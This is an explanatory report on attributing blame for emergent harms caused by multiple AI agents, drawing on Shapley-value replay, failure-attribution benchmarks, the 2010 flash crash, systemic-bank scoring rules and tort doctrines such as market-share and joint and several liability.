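1. Choose a safe substitute for each action. In the economy the agent works and spends at a fixed rate of 80%, in the market it holds its shares, and in the social network it does nothing.
2. Begin with every action replaced by its safe substitute.
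3. Restore the real actions one at a time in a random order, rerun the simulation after each, and charge the action with the resulting change in risk.
4. Repeat this for 1,000 random orders and average the charges.
5. Add up the averages for each agent, each moment or each type of behaviour.

In the simulated economy, actions in roughly the first fifth to the first half of a run accounted for most of the eventual risk, so an investigator who examined only the last few steps would have missed the origin of the inflation. In the other two simulations, most of the risk built up shortly before the event.

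Tang and colleagues measure how concentrated responsibility was using a Gini coefficient, which is zero when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group accounts for everything. Averages ranged from about 0.33 to 0.61 across models and simulations. They conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, but these figures describe fairly moderate concentration. The coefficient would be roughly 0.61 if four of ten agents shared all the responsibility equally, and roughly 0.33 if 13 of 20 did. The calculation also doesn't distinguish agents that raised the risk from those that lowered it, so some of the concentration may come from agents that reduced the risk.

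The scores were checked by replacing the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones. In the market, this cut risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the model, while replacing randomly chosen actions had effects ranging from a 5% rise to an 8% fall. Asking a language model to score the actions did no better than choosing at random in the market. *AgenTracer*, a smaller model trained on replayed failures, did considerably better than random but usually worse than the Shapley value. In the economy, replacing ten actions cut risk by as much as 57% or as little as 1%.

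These results are encouraging for incidents that an operator can simulate, but they have limits. Tang and colleagues compared the 1,000-order estimates with exact Shapley values only for runs with four agents and five steps, which have 20 actions instead of hundreds. They analysed five extreme events for each combination of model and simulation, and most of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are small and old. The test of replacing actions uses the same expert-chosen substitutes as the attribution, so it cannot show whether those substitutes were sensible.

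### Fixed replays and free replays

Tang and colleagues force every restored action to happen as it originally did. This avoids asking a language model to decide again, but the agents cannot react to the changes. Suppose trader P sells, trader Q sells because P did, and each sale lowers the price by 1%. If the replay forces Q to sell even when P does not, each has a Shapley share of 1 percentage point. If Q can react, it sells only when P does, so P's share rises to 1.5 points and Q's falls to 0.5. A fixed replay can therefore shift responsibility from the agent that set off a chain of reactions to those that reacted.

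A free replay has a different problem, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent grants half of all polite requests and half of all blunt ones, and on the day of the incident it granted a polite one. It would have granted a blunt request too if the same chance events lead it to grant both kinds, but would have refused if the events that lead it to grant one kind lead it to refuse the other. Both explanations fit every possible record of the agent's behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that an investigator has to assume a causal model in such cases, and that the assumption may determine who counts as a cause.

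The investigator can avoid much of this by running each version many times. If the harm recurs in 80 of 100 replays with the original action and in 30 of 100 with the substitute, the action raised the probability of harm by about 50 percentage points. This estimate helps prevent the next incident, but it doesn't establish whether this one would have happened without the action.

### Asking a language model to read the logs

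Hundreds of replays may be too slow or expensive, and many systems cannot be rerun at all. In automated failure attribution, a cheaper approach, a language model reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and step at fault. In the original 2025 tests on Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs, the best methods named the right agent fairly often but seldom the right step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5% and 8.8% on the collection's two parts.

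Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on short runs averaging 9 steps and longer runs averaging 29. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for Opus 5 with a method that maps how the parts of a run influenced one another.

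| Model and method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5, simple prompt | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Opus 5, influence graph | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

The last row appears to come from a larger set of runs than the other rows, so it does not show that the graph made Opus 5 worse on long runs. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues probably had only about 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 would be a single case.

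Naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the long runs but the right step in only 6.9%. That may be accurate enough to decide which agent's logs to read first, but an operator who acted on the model's explanation would usually fix the wrong thing.

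Zheng and colleagues found that a model's internal activity may contain more information about the fault than its answers do. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, identified the faulty step in 48% of the short runs, while the model itself identified it in at most 14%. Some of that gain may come not from information about the failure itself but from the classifier learning where labelled errors tend to occur in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter* identifies this positional pattern as the main confounding factor in such tests.

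The right answers are open to dispute. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Chen and colleagues look for the point where the failure became inevitable, so they assign the failure to a checking agent if it should have caught an earlier mistake and did not. In the AI Village search, the earliest mistake was o3's reference to the missing list, but a later agent might be at fault under Chen and colleagues' definition. Even with a shared definition and complete records, the experts who labelled failures for Chen and colleagues agreed only moderately well about which step was responsible, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing any one of several steps might have prevented the same failure.

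*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor with 12,326 failed runs, avoids some of this ambiguity by creating the failures deliberately. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at one step and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the runs that the error turned from success into failure, so the inserted step passes the but-for test by construction. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly saturated on the runs with a single agent, and therefore tests only the 1,750 text runs with several agents.

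But inserted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word-based classifier that looked at one step at a time, so it could not compare a claim with earlier events. It still found 95% to 100% of the errors in two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*. In one of these systems, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training scored 56% to 59%, and their scores fell by at most 9 points.

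On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a similar classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. An operator choosing a tool for real incidents should therefore give most weight to each tool's results on natural errors.

High accuracy on any of these benchmarks is also weak evidence that a model can trace the cause of emergent harm. The tests score a model on finding one faulty step, but when A, B and C overload the service, every request is reasonable and there is no faulty step to find. A model that has learned always to name a culprit may well name one anyway.

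### Reporting a range

An investigator can often narrow the possibilities without settling on one answer. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a cautious rule based on William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The investigator calculates each agent's blame under every account of the agents' behaviour that fits the evidence, then assigns each agent its lowest figure. In their simulations, relying on a single best guess typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.

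This caution may leave much of the loss unassigned. A's Shapley share of the $40,000 ranged from $13,333 to the whole amount, depending on what would have replaced an absent agent, while B's and C's shares each ranged from zero to $13,333. Taking the lowest figure for each agent would assign $13,333 to A and nothing to B or C, which accounts for only a third of the loss. Reporting the full range and the assumption behind each figure would be more informative, because whoever uses the result could then choose the assumption that fits their purpose.

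### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market crashed within minutes, then recovered most of its losses almost as quickly. Investigators first had difficulty securing the records, because no single log covered orders across all the exchanges. Regulators took almost five months to publish their reconstruction. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the industry to build such a log, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

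The regulators' report, published in September 2010, emphasised one large sale. At 2:32 p.m., in a market that was already falling, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

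In April 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as if traders wanted to sell more than they did. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but neither offence required prosecutors to prove that he caused the crash.

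Academic studies put more emphasis on how the traders interacted. In *The Flash Crash*, Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records that identified individual trading accounts and found that high-speed traders did not change their usual pattern of trading when prices collapsed. That pattern did little harm on other days but made the fall worse under heavy selling. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin (2017) concluded that the large sale and the state of the market were enough to produce the crash without Sarao, and that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it.

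These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the day with different baselines. If the fund company had sold nothing, there might have been no crash. But it could also have sold the same number of contracts more slowly. A sale of that size within the previous year had taken it more than five hours. Compared with a slower sale, the cause is the design of the selling program, not the decision to sell. If Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin are right, Sarao's orders fail the but-for test. They could still have a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1, if a somewhat smaller sale would have caused a crash only with their help. Each high-speed trader is probably like a voter in an 11–0 election, since the others would have kept trading if one had stopped.

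Nobody could replay the market, but an automatic safeguard provided similar evidence. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, although the fund company's program continued selling until about 2:51. This suggests that the sale could not keep prices falling without the rapid reactions that the pause interrupted. But this is only one observation, and buyers might have been about to return anyway. An operator that can replay its agents could insert the same pause at fifty different moments, or leave it out, and compare the results.

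## Choosing which agents to supervise more closely

A replay can show which agent drove an incident, but a supervisor with limited staff has to choose which agents to watch before anything goes wrong. Bank regulators have made a similar choice every year since 2011, when the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of regulators and central banks, first published a list of global systemically important banks. According to the FSB (2025), listed banks must hold extra capital, plan for their own orderly failure and meet higher expectations from supervisors. The list is not based on the systemic risk measures ΔCoVaR, MES or SRISK.

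### Scoring banks by their share of the total

Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a bank's score is an average of its shares of various kinds of banking activity. For each indicator,

score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. The 13 indicators fall into five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the final score.

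| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans, securities and commitments |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts across borders |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, securities issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, securities underwritten, trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale |

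Substitutability refers to how hard it would be for customers to replace the bank's services. The Committee found in 2013 that this category influenced the results more than intended, so it capped the category score at 500.

Banks with at least 130 points go on the list and are placed in one of five buckets. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the thresholds and the extra capital, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The last column shows the list of 25 November 2026, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

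| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley |

The empty top bucket deters growth, since JPMorgan's capital requirement would rise by one percentage point if the bank grew enough to enter that bucket. Supervisors may overrule the score, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence that others can check.

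### Why the list does not use share prices

The Basel Committee prefers indicators because they cover many aspects of a bank's importance, are fairly simple, and are more robust than the available models or a small set of market variables. The large estimation errors in MES and ΔCoVaR support the last point.

The Committee also wanted to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, leaving aside how likely the failure is, so a very safe bank and one close to collapse can have the same Basel score. That makes sense if other rules deal with the likelihood of failure, as ordinary capital requirements do for banks. SRISK combines the likelihood and the damage in one measure.

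*CoVaR with volatility clustering, heavy tails and non-linear dependence* (Bianchi, De Luca and Rivieccio, 2020) compared the two approaches for ten euro-area banks from 2013 to 2018. The paper recalculated the Basel scores within this group and converted each bank's ΔCoVaR into a share of the group's total. On average the two figures differed by about 50% of the Basel score, so a bank with 1,000 points might have had 500 or 1,500 by ΔCoVaR. Reweighting the five categories to match the figures as closely as possible left only size and interconnectedness with any weight, and the gap was still about 30%.

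This comparison concerns the size of the scores, and the two lists could still rank the banks similarly. ΔCoVaR also varied little between the ten banks, probably in part because Bianchi and colleagues used it in percentage terms.

### Flaws in the arithmetic

Even when categories have equal weights, those whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. If marks on one exam run from 0 to 100 and marks on another from 45 to 55, the first exam largely decides who comes top. In *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring*, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2016) found this problem in data for 106 banks at the end of 2014. Before the cap, the standard deviation of scores was 183 points for substitutability and 96 for interconnectedness.

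The cap reduces that influence, but a bank far above it needs the same capital whether it gives up some of its custody business or takes on more. JPMorgan's substitutability score was 1,168, more than twice the cap. The cap lowered its total score from 629 to 495, which moved it down a bucket from the top one. Citigroup also dropped a bucket. Together the two banks needed €17.12 billion less capital, of which JPMorgan accounted for €12.13 billion. The cap is still in force.

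Benoit and colleagues recommend dividing each category by its standard deviation instead. This method selected the same 30 banks as the official list for that year, but for the year before, it selected only 26 of the banks on the official list. It would have raised the requirement for ICBC by €8.4 billion and cut HSBC's by €5 billion. Those amounts depend partly on new bucket boundaries, which Benoit and colleagues placed at gaps in the scores.

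A bank's share can also change for reasons outside its control. In a letter to the Basel Committee, Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2017) point out that the score converts all indicators into euros. JPMorgan cut its indicators significantly in dollar terms between 2014 and 2015, but the dollar's rise against the euro cancelled the whole reduction. Using fixed exchange rates in the calculation would solve this. The effect of other banks' decisions is harder to remove. If a bank has 3% of the total for every indicator and all the other banks shrink by a tenth, its score rises from 300 to 332, which moves it up a bucket.

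Shares also don't show growth in the whole system. Total exposures in the sample rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee. A bank with €900 billion in exposures would have scored 136 for size in 2013 but 80 in 2024. For banks this drift is slow and partly reflects inflation. But if every operator of AI agents ran ten times as many agents next year, no operator's share would change, even though the agents might overload services that easily handled the earlier load. A list of agents therefore needs some absolute thresholds, such as the number of requests a shared service can handle.

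### Shrinking for the reporting date

Many of the indicators measure amounts on a single day at the end of the year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking briefly. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* that listed banks in the European Union shrink enough at year-end to reduce their extra capital or stay off the list. They do this partly by cutting lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.

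Banks also cut derivatives at year-end for other reasons, so the fall alone does not show that the list caused it. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, separated the causes with a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in behaviour between a group subject to a rule and one that is not. They attribute about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the scoring rules. That half amounts to 3–5% of global activity each year.

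Banks gain most from shrinking when their scores are just above a threshold. If a bank with 8% of all privately traded derivatives cuts them by a quarter, its score falls by only about 13 points, because that indicator has a weight of one fifteenth. For most banks, this would not change the capital requirement. But a bank with 335 points and risk-weighted assets of €1 trillion would drop below a threshold and need €5 billion less capital.

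Benoit and colleagues saw no clustering of banks just below the thresholds in the 2015 list, which seems to conflict with this evidence. But they had only 30 listed banks. A bank also can't know its exact score in advance, because the score depends on the other banks' totals, so a bank trying to stay under a threshold would sensibly aim well below it.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" and proposed that banks report averages over the year, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* (2024). Averages would work less well for AI agents. If an operator runs 100 copies of an agent on each of the first 29 days of a 30-day month and 10,000 on the last day, the daily average is 430, but any overload would probably come on the last day. Since an operator can stop thousands of copies in seconds, a supervisor should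 ask for both the peak and the average and take them from continuous logs.

### MetLife's challenge in court

American law also lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators, place individual non-bank firms under stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife for this supervision in December 2014. MetLife sued, and a federal district judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation on 30 March 2016.

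She did not rule that MetLife was harmless. Her objections concerned how the council had reached its decision:

- The council's own guidance said that it would assess how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress, but it simply assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow.
- It assumed that MetLife's failure would cause serious losses to other firms without properly estimating them.
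- It refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

The first objection concerns the distinction between how likely a firm is to fail and how much impact its failure would have, which the Basel Committee drew deliberately. A regulator may be able to list firms by impact alone, but it has to adopt that rule openly and follow it. An AI regulator that promised to consider how likely an agent is to fail, but ranked agents only by their permissions, would be open to the same objection.

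The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. By the end of that year, none of the four non-banks the council had designated remained on its list. One of them, GE Capital, had left by selling most of its lending businesses. Regulators hope for that response, which is different from shrinking for a day.

In December 2019 the council adopted guidance that made designation a last resort. It would first try to deal with risky activities across a whole industry, and would designate a single firm only after assessing the likelihood of distress and finding that the benefits outweighed the costs. New guidance in November 2023 removed those conditions, although the underlying statute had not changed. The court's demand for a cost assessment was thus formal policy for about four years.

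### What to put on the list

The Basel rules score each banking group as a whole, so a bank cannot lower its score by moving business between subsidiaries. For AI agents, there are at least four possible units to score.

| Unit | What a supervisor could require | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Running agent | Narrower permissions, human approval | It may exist for only minutes, and copies are cheap |
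| Operator | Logs, tests, staff who can step in | Many operators may share the same fault |
| Base model | Tests before release, gradual updates | The developer may not know what the agents do |
| Shared tool or protocol | Spare capacity, limits on use, a backup | An open protocol may have no owner |

An official list of individual running agents would be out of date by the time it came out. The Financial Stability Board's November 2025 list of systemically important banks used data from the end of 2024, and few agents last that long. Operators are a better main unit of supervision because they persist, keep records and can carry out instructions.

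A list of operators would still miss the risk that a problem in a shared model affects many of them at once. The Basel score has the same gap. If 100 identical banks each had 1% of every activity, each would score 100 and none would be on the list, even if they all held the same securities and those were about to fail. Shared components therefore need a separate list. American regulators have a separate category for clearing houses and payment systems, and in 2012 they designated eight of them. A login service or base model that thousands of operators use plays a similar role.

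### What a supervisor can observe

Five indicators would cover most of what makes an agent dangerous to a system, and operators can already measure each one at least roughly.

| Indicator | Source of the figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Logs, or bills from the model's supplier | The operator can pause copies when someone counts |
| Permissions | Account settings and credentials | Several harmless permissions may be dangerous together |
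| Dependents | Records of messages and files | Direct links leave out agents further down the chain |
| Substitutability | A drill in which staff switch the agent off | The replacement may run on the same model |
| Shared components | A list of models, tools and data sources | Two suppliers may rely on the same third company |

A company could average these figures into one score, as the Basel Committee does. For example, it might have three systems of agents and calculate each system's share of the company's total for three indicators.

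| System | Running copies | Dependents | Actions nobody can undo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises documents | 90% | 10% | 0% | 33% |
| Checks logins | 1% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Makes payments | 9% | 10% | 90% | 36% |

The averages are almost equal, but the systems need different precautions. The login system needs a tested backup, and the payment system needs a limit on how much it can spend without approval. The system that summarises documents may need neither. A single score makes sense for banks because the main remedy, extra capital, is the same for all of them. For agents, it would be better to set a separate threshold for each indicator and tie it to a matching precaution. This also avoids choosing weights. In a market where one operator runs ten agents and another runs a million, an unadjusted average would mostly rank operators by how many agents they run.

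### Thresholds, sliding scales and rules for everyone

With buckets, one extra point can raise the capital requirement of a bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets by €5 billion. If the requirement instead rose steadily, by half a percentage point for every 100 points, each point would add €50 million. The bank would then have the same incentive to reduce its risk at 280 points as at 330, and less to gain from briefly lowering its score below a threshold.

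Small scoring errors affect fewer banks with buckets than with a sliding scale. If scores are accurate to within five points and spread evenly, at most about one bank in ten could be in the wrong bucket, while on a sliding scale nearly every bank would pay slightly the wrong amount. For agents, the choice should depend on the precaution. A threshold suits backup testing, because an operator either tests its backup or doesn't. Hours of auditing or the size of an insurance policy can rise gradually.

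Some precautions should apply to every agent. Logging, a named operator and a working off switch require so few resources that limiting them to selected agents would rarely be worthwhile. A universal rule also gives operators no reason to split their agents into smaller groups to stay below a threshold, and it works where the harm comes from many participants too small to reach one.

A targeted list still requires every member to report data, because nobody can identify the most important members without data on the others. The Basel Committee collects figures from at least 75 banks to choose 29. It also expects every bank with exposures above €200 billion to publish its indicators, and Benoit and colleagues used these to recalculate the official list and find its flaws.

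### AI rules and the reach of models

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses the term to mean the risk of large-scale harm from highly capable models, which is broader than the risk of a system failing. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

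The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The burden of proof therefore starts with the developer, whereas in the MetLife case it fell on the American council. A developer can't reduce a model's training computation for a reporting date, as a bank can with its derivatives. But training computation is a poor guide to how many people or firms rely on the model.

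The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test is closer to the Basel indicators for size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead places its strictest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million.

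Neither law uses the links between agents as a criterion. A supervisor could not tell from training computation, revenue or the number of users whether 10,000 businesses run isolated assistants or agents that all wait for one another's output.

### Identifiers and registries

Supervisors need a way to tell who operates each agent before they can count an operator's agents or find out which of them share a model. The financial industry had a similar problem when Lehman Brothers failed and its trading partners struggled to work out which of its many companies owed them money. Regulators responded by creating the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each firm, and later added records of which firm owns which.

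*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier that others could use to look up its safety certificates, incident record and other information. The most useful entries for a supervisor would be the operator, the base model and the permissions. Since a central office could hardly process thousands of new agents a minute, a registry could hold one entry for each deployment and let the operator issue identifiers to individual copies.

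Such identifiers are not yet standard. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity as missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. They also distinguish three settings, and a registry would be more workable in some than in others. A company that governs all the agents in a system can give each one an identifier. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, the platform can refuse entry to agents without one. On the open internet no central authority governs the agents, so a registry would depend on websites, payment services and other agents turning unregistered agents away. An operator that wanted to avoid supervision could still use services that did not check for registration.

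## Dividing legal liability among developers, operators and users

A victim can use an identifier to find out whose agent took part in an incident, but still needs a legal rule that requires somebody to pay. Courts decide who owes the victim separately from how the defendants divide the loss among themselves, so one defendant may have to pay the victim in full and then recover most of the money from the others.

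Suppose agents A, B and C sent 50, 30 and 30 requests to a service that could handle 70, and the overload cost other people $40,000. Suppose also that each agent has a different operator, and that all three operators are legally at fault because they ignored the service's warnings. This second assumption may be generous to the victims, because many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial losses that a stranger causes by carelessness. Victims who lost only money may need a contract or a special statute to claim it back.

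### Collecting from one defendant or from all

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $40,000 from any one operator if they prove that it helped cause the harm. They don't have to prove how much of the harm it caused. If B's operator pays, it can then claim contributions from the other two. If C's operator is insolvent or nobody can identify it, the remaining operators bear its share. With Shapley shares, B's operator would recover $16,667 from A's and be left with $23,333, twice its own share. Some courts would instead divide C's $11,667 share between the two solvent operators in proportion to their own shares, so A's would pay $23,529 and B's $16,471.

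Proportionate liability, also called several liability, limits each operator's debt to its own share. The victims must find and sue all three operators, and the court must set the shares before the victims get paid. If the court set the shares by load, the victims would collect $18,182 from A's operator and $10,909 from B's. If C's operator couldn't pay, they would lose the remaining $10,909.

### When nobody knows whose product did the damage

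Judith Sindell developed a tumour because her mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell which of them had made her mother's pills. California already had a rule for a similar problem from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and one of them hit his eye. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the shot was not his.

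In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply that rule unchanged, because the appeal involved only five of the 200 companies and the one that made the pills might not be among them. The court instead created market-share liability. A plaintiff must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug, which the court did not define. Each maker then owes a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

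The Supreme Court of California held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each maker owes only its own share, so the victim bears a maker's share of the loss when that maker is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts. The court also refused to increase the other makers' shares to cover the shortfall.

Market-share liability doesn't suit the overloaded service, where all three agents are known to have contributed. It would suit a case in which the three operators run copies of the same agent, one copy destroys a database worth $40,000, and no log shows which copy did it. If market share were measured by requests, the operators would owe the same amounts as under proportionate liability by load. If only A's and B's operators were in court, the victim would collect $29,091. Under the scaling that the court rejected, they would have owed $25,000 and $15,000 respectively.

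Under market-share liability, each operator would, over many incidents, pay for roughly the harm its own copies caused, provided that every request carried the same risk. That assumption was plausible for pills made to one formula, but it is much less plausible for agents with different instructions and permissions, even if they run on the same base model. The dissenting judges in *Sindell* objected that a company with a small market share would have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the injury.

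### Pollution and the burden of proving a share

Under CERCLA, a 1980 American statute on contaminated land, the owners of a polluted site are liable for its clean-up without proof of fault. Their liability is joint and several by default, but a defendant who proves that there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm pays only a part.

The leading case, *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), concerned a chemical distributor in California that had spilled pesticides for 28 years and then become insolvent. By 1998 the authorities had spent more than $8 million on the site. Two railways owned a small part of the land. The trial judge calculated their share as follows:

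1. They owned 19% of the area.
2. The distributor had leased it for 45% of the time that it was in business.
3. The two chemicals that mattered on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination.
4. The product of the three figures is about 6%, and a 50% allowance for error raises it to 9%.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted 9%, although it found less support for the third step, because leaving out both the chemicals and the allowance for error would give 9% anyway. The railways would owe $720,000 of the $8 million in costs. The law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) points out that this left the government with a substantial "orphan share" that it could not collect from anyone. Many lawyers expected more defendants to escape joint and several liability in this way, but Brady's *CERCLA Apportionment Following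 Burlington Northern* (2014) reports that it remained common in such cases.

If the same rule applied to the overloaded service, each operator would owe $40,000 unless it proved a smaller share. B's operator could produce logs showing that B sent about 27% of the requests. With a 50% allowance for error, it would owe about 41%, or $16,364. Load is a debatable basis for dividing liability. In the railways' case, the government's lawyers objected that the trial judge had not found what the clean-up would have cost if the railways' land had been the only source of pollution. For emergent harm, the equivalent cost would be zero for every agent, because no agent would have caused the harm alone.

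| Rule | What the victims must prove | Collected if C's operator is insolvent | Who bears the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Each defendant helped cause the harm | $40,000 | The other operators |
| Proportionate, by load | The same, and each defendant's share | $29,091 | The victims |
| Market share | The defendants supplied a substantial share of an interchangeable product | $29,091 | The victims |
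| Pollution rule | Each defendant is in a class that the statute makes liable | $40,000, or less if defendants prove their shares | The other operators, or the victims if shares are proved |

### Shapley shares for contribution claims

Once one operator has paid the victim, its contribution claims against the others require a rule for dividing the loss. Under French law, as Bruno Deffains describes it in a preface to a reissue of Ferey and Dehez (2016), *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, those liable share the loss according to the seriousness of their faults and their causal roles. If nobody was at fault, only causal roles count, and equal shares are the fallback. These principles include no method for turning a causal role into a number.

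Ferey and Dehez start from the premise that each wrongdoer, and each group of wrongdoers, should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage that its participation added. They call a judgment within these limits unobjectionable, and show that Shapley shares stay within them in the cases they study, including those where each wrongdoer makes an earlier injury worse.

They also argue that American law already contains the same logic. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of tort law, an influential summary, recommends that courts first divide the loss into parts according to who caused them, and then divide each part by degree of responsibility. In the three-agent example, the first step would separate the ten excess requests that A and B cause without C, the ten that A and C cause without B, and the 20 that arise only when all three are active.

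| Part of the loss | Agents needed | Equal responsibility | A's operator twice as responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | A and B | $5,000 each | A $6,667, B $3,333 |
| $10,000 | A and C | $5,000 each | A $6,667, C $3,333 |
| $20,000 | A, B and C | $6,667 each | A $10,000, B and C $5,000 each |
| Total $40,000 | | A $16,667, B and C $11,667 each | A $23,333, B and C $8,333 each |

The equal split reproduces the ordinary Shapley shares, and the last column is a weighted Shapley value, in which the weights stand for fault.

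Courts have reached similar results without the mathematics. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The English Court of Appeal valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank liable for all of the first sum and 25% of the second, and the hospital trust for the remaining 75%, so the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. If the amputation damages had been split equally, the bank would have borne £109,949.

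A cascade of agents has the same structure. Say the first agent misreads an order and causes $6,000 of damage, the second acts on the mistake and adds $4,000, and the third adds $9,000. Each agent splits the damage it adds equally with the agents before it and pays nothing for earlier damage, so the shares are $11,000, $5,000 and $3,000.

### Objections to the formula

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) stress that a causal connection to a harm is usually necessary for legal liability but never enough. They also warn against blaming the person nearest to the harm, who is often a user or supervisor with little control over the system. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't owe damages, so a court must divide any share of liability it assigns to an agent among the people and firms behind it. For example, the developer may have built an agent that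 retries failed requests without pausing, the operator may have set no limit, and a user may have asked for a job to be finished within the hour. Removing any one of these factors might have prevented the resulting overload, but few judges would hold the user liable for a third of the damage.

Weights can reflect such differences, but then the division depends mostly on the judge's view of fault. The limits on acceptable judgments rule out very few divisions when the harm is emergent. For example, a judgment that charges the operators of B and C $20,000 each and the operator of A nothing is unobjectionable by Ferey and Dehez's definition, even though B and C cause no harm without A.

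When either of two causes would have been enough to produce the whole loss, no judgment can make each party pay at least what it would have caused alone and at most what it added to the loss caused by the other. If two agents each order the deletion of the same file, the minimum for each is the whole loss, but the maximum is zero because the other's order would have deleted the file anyway. The Shapley value still gives an equal split, and Ferey and Dehez extend it to such cases in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*.

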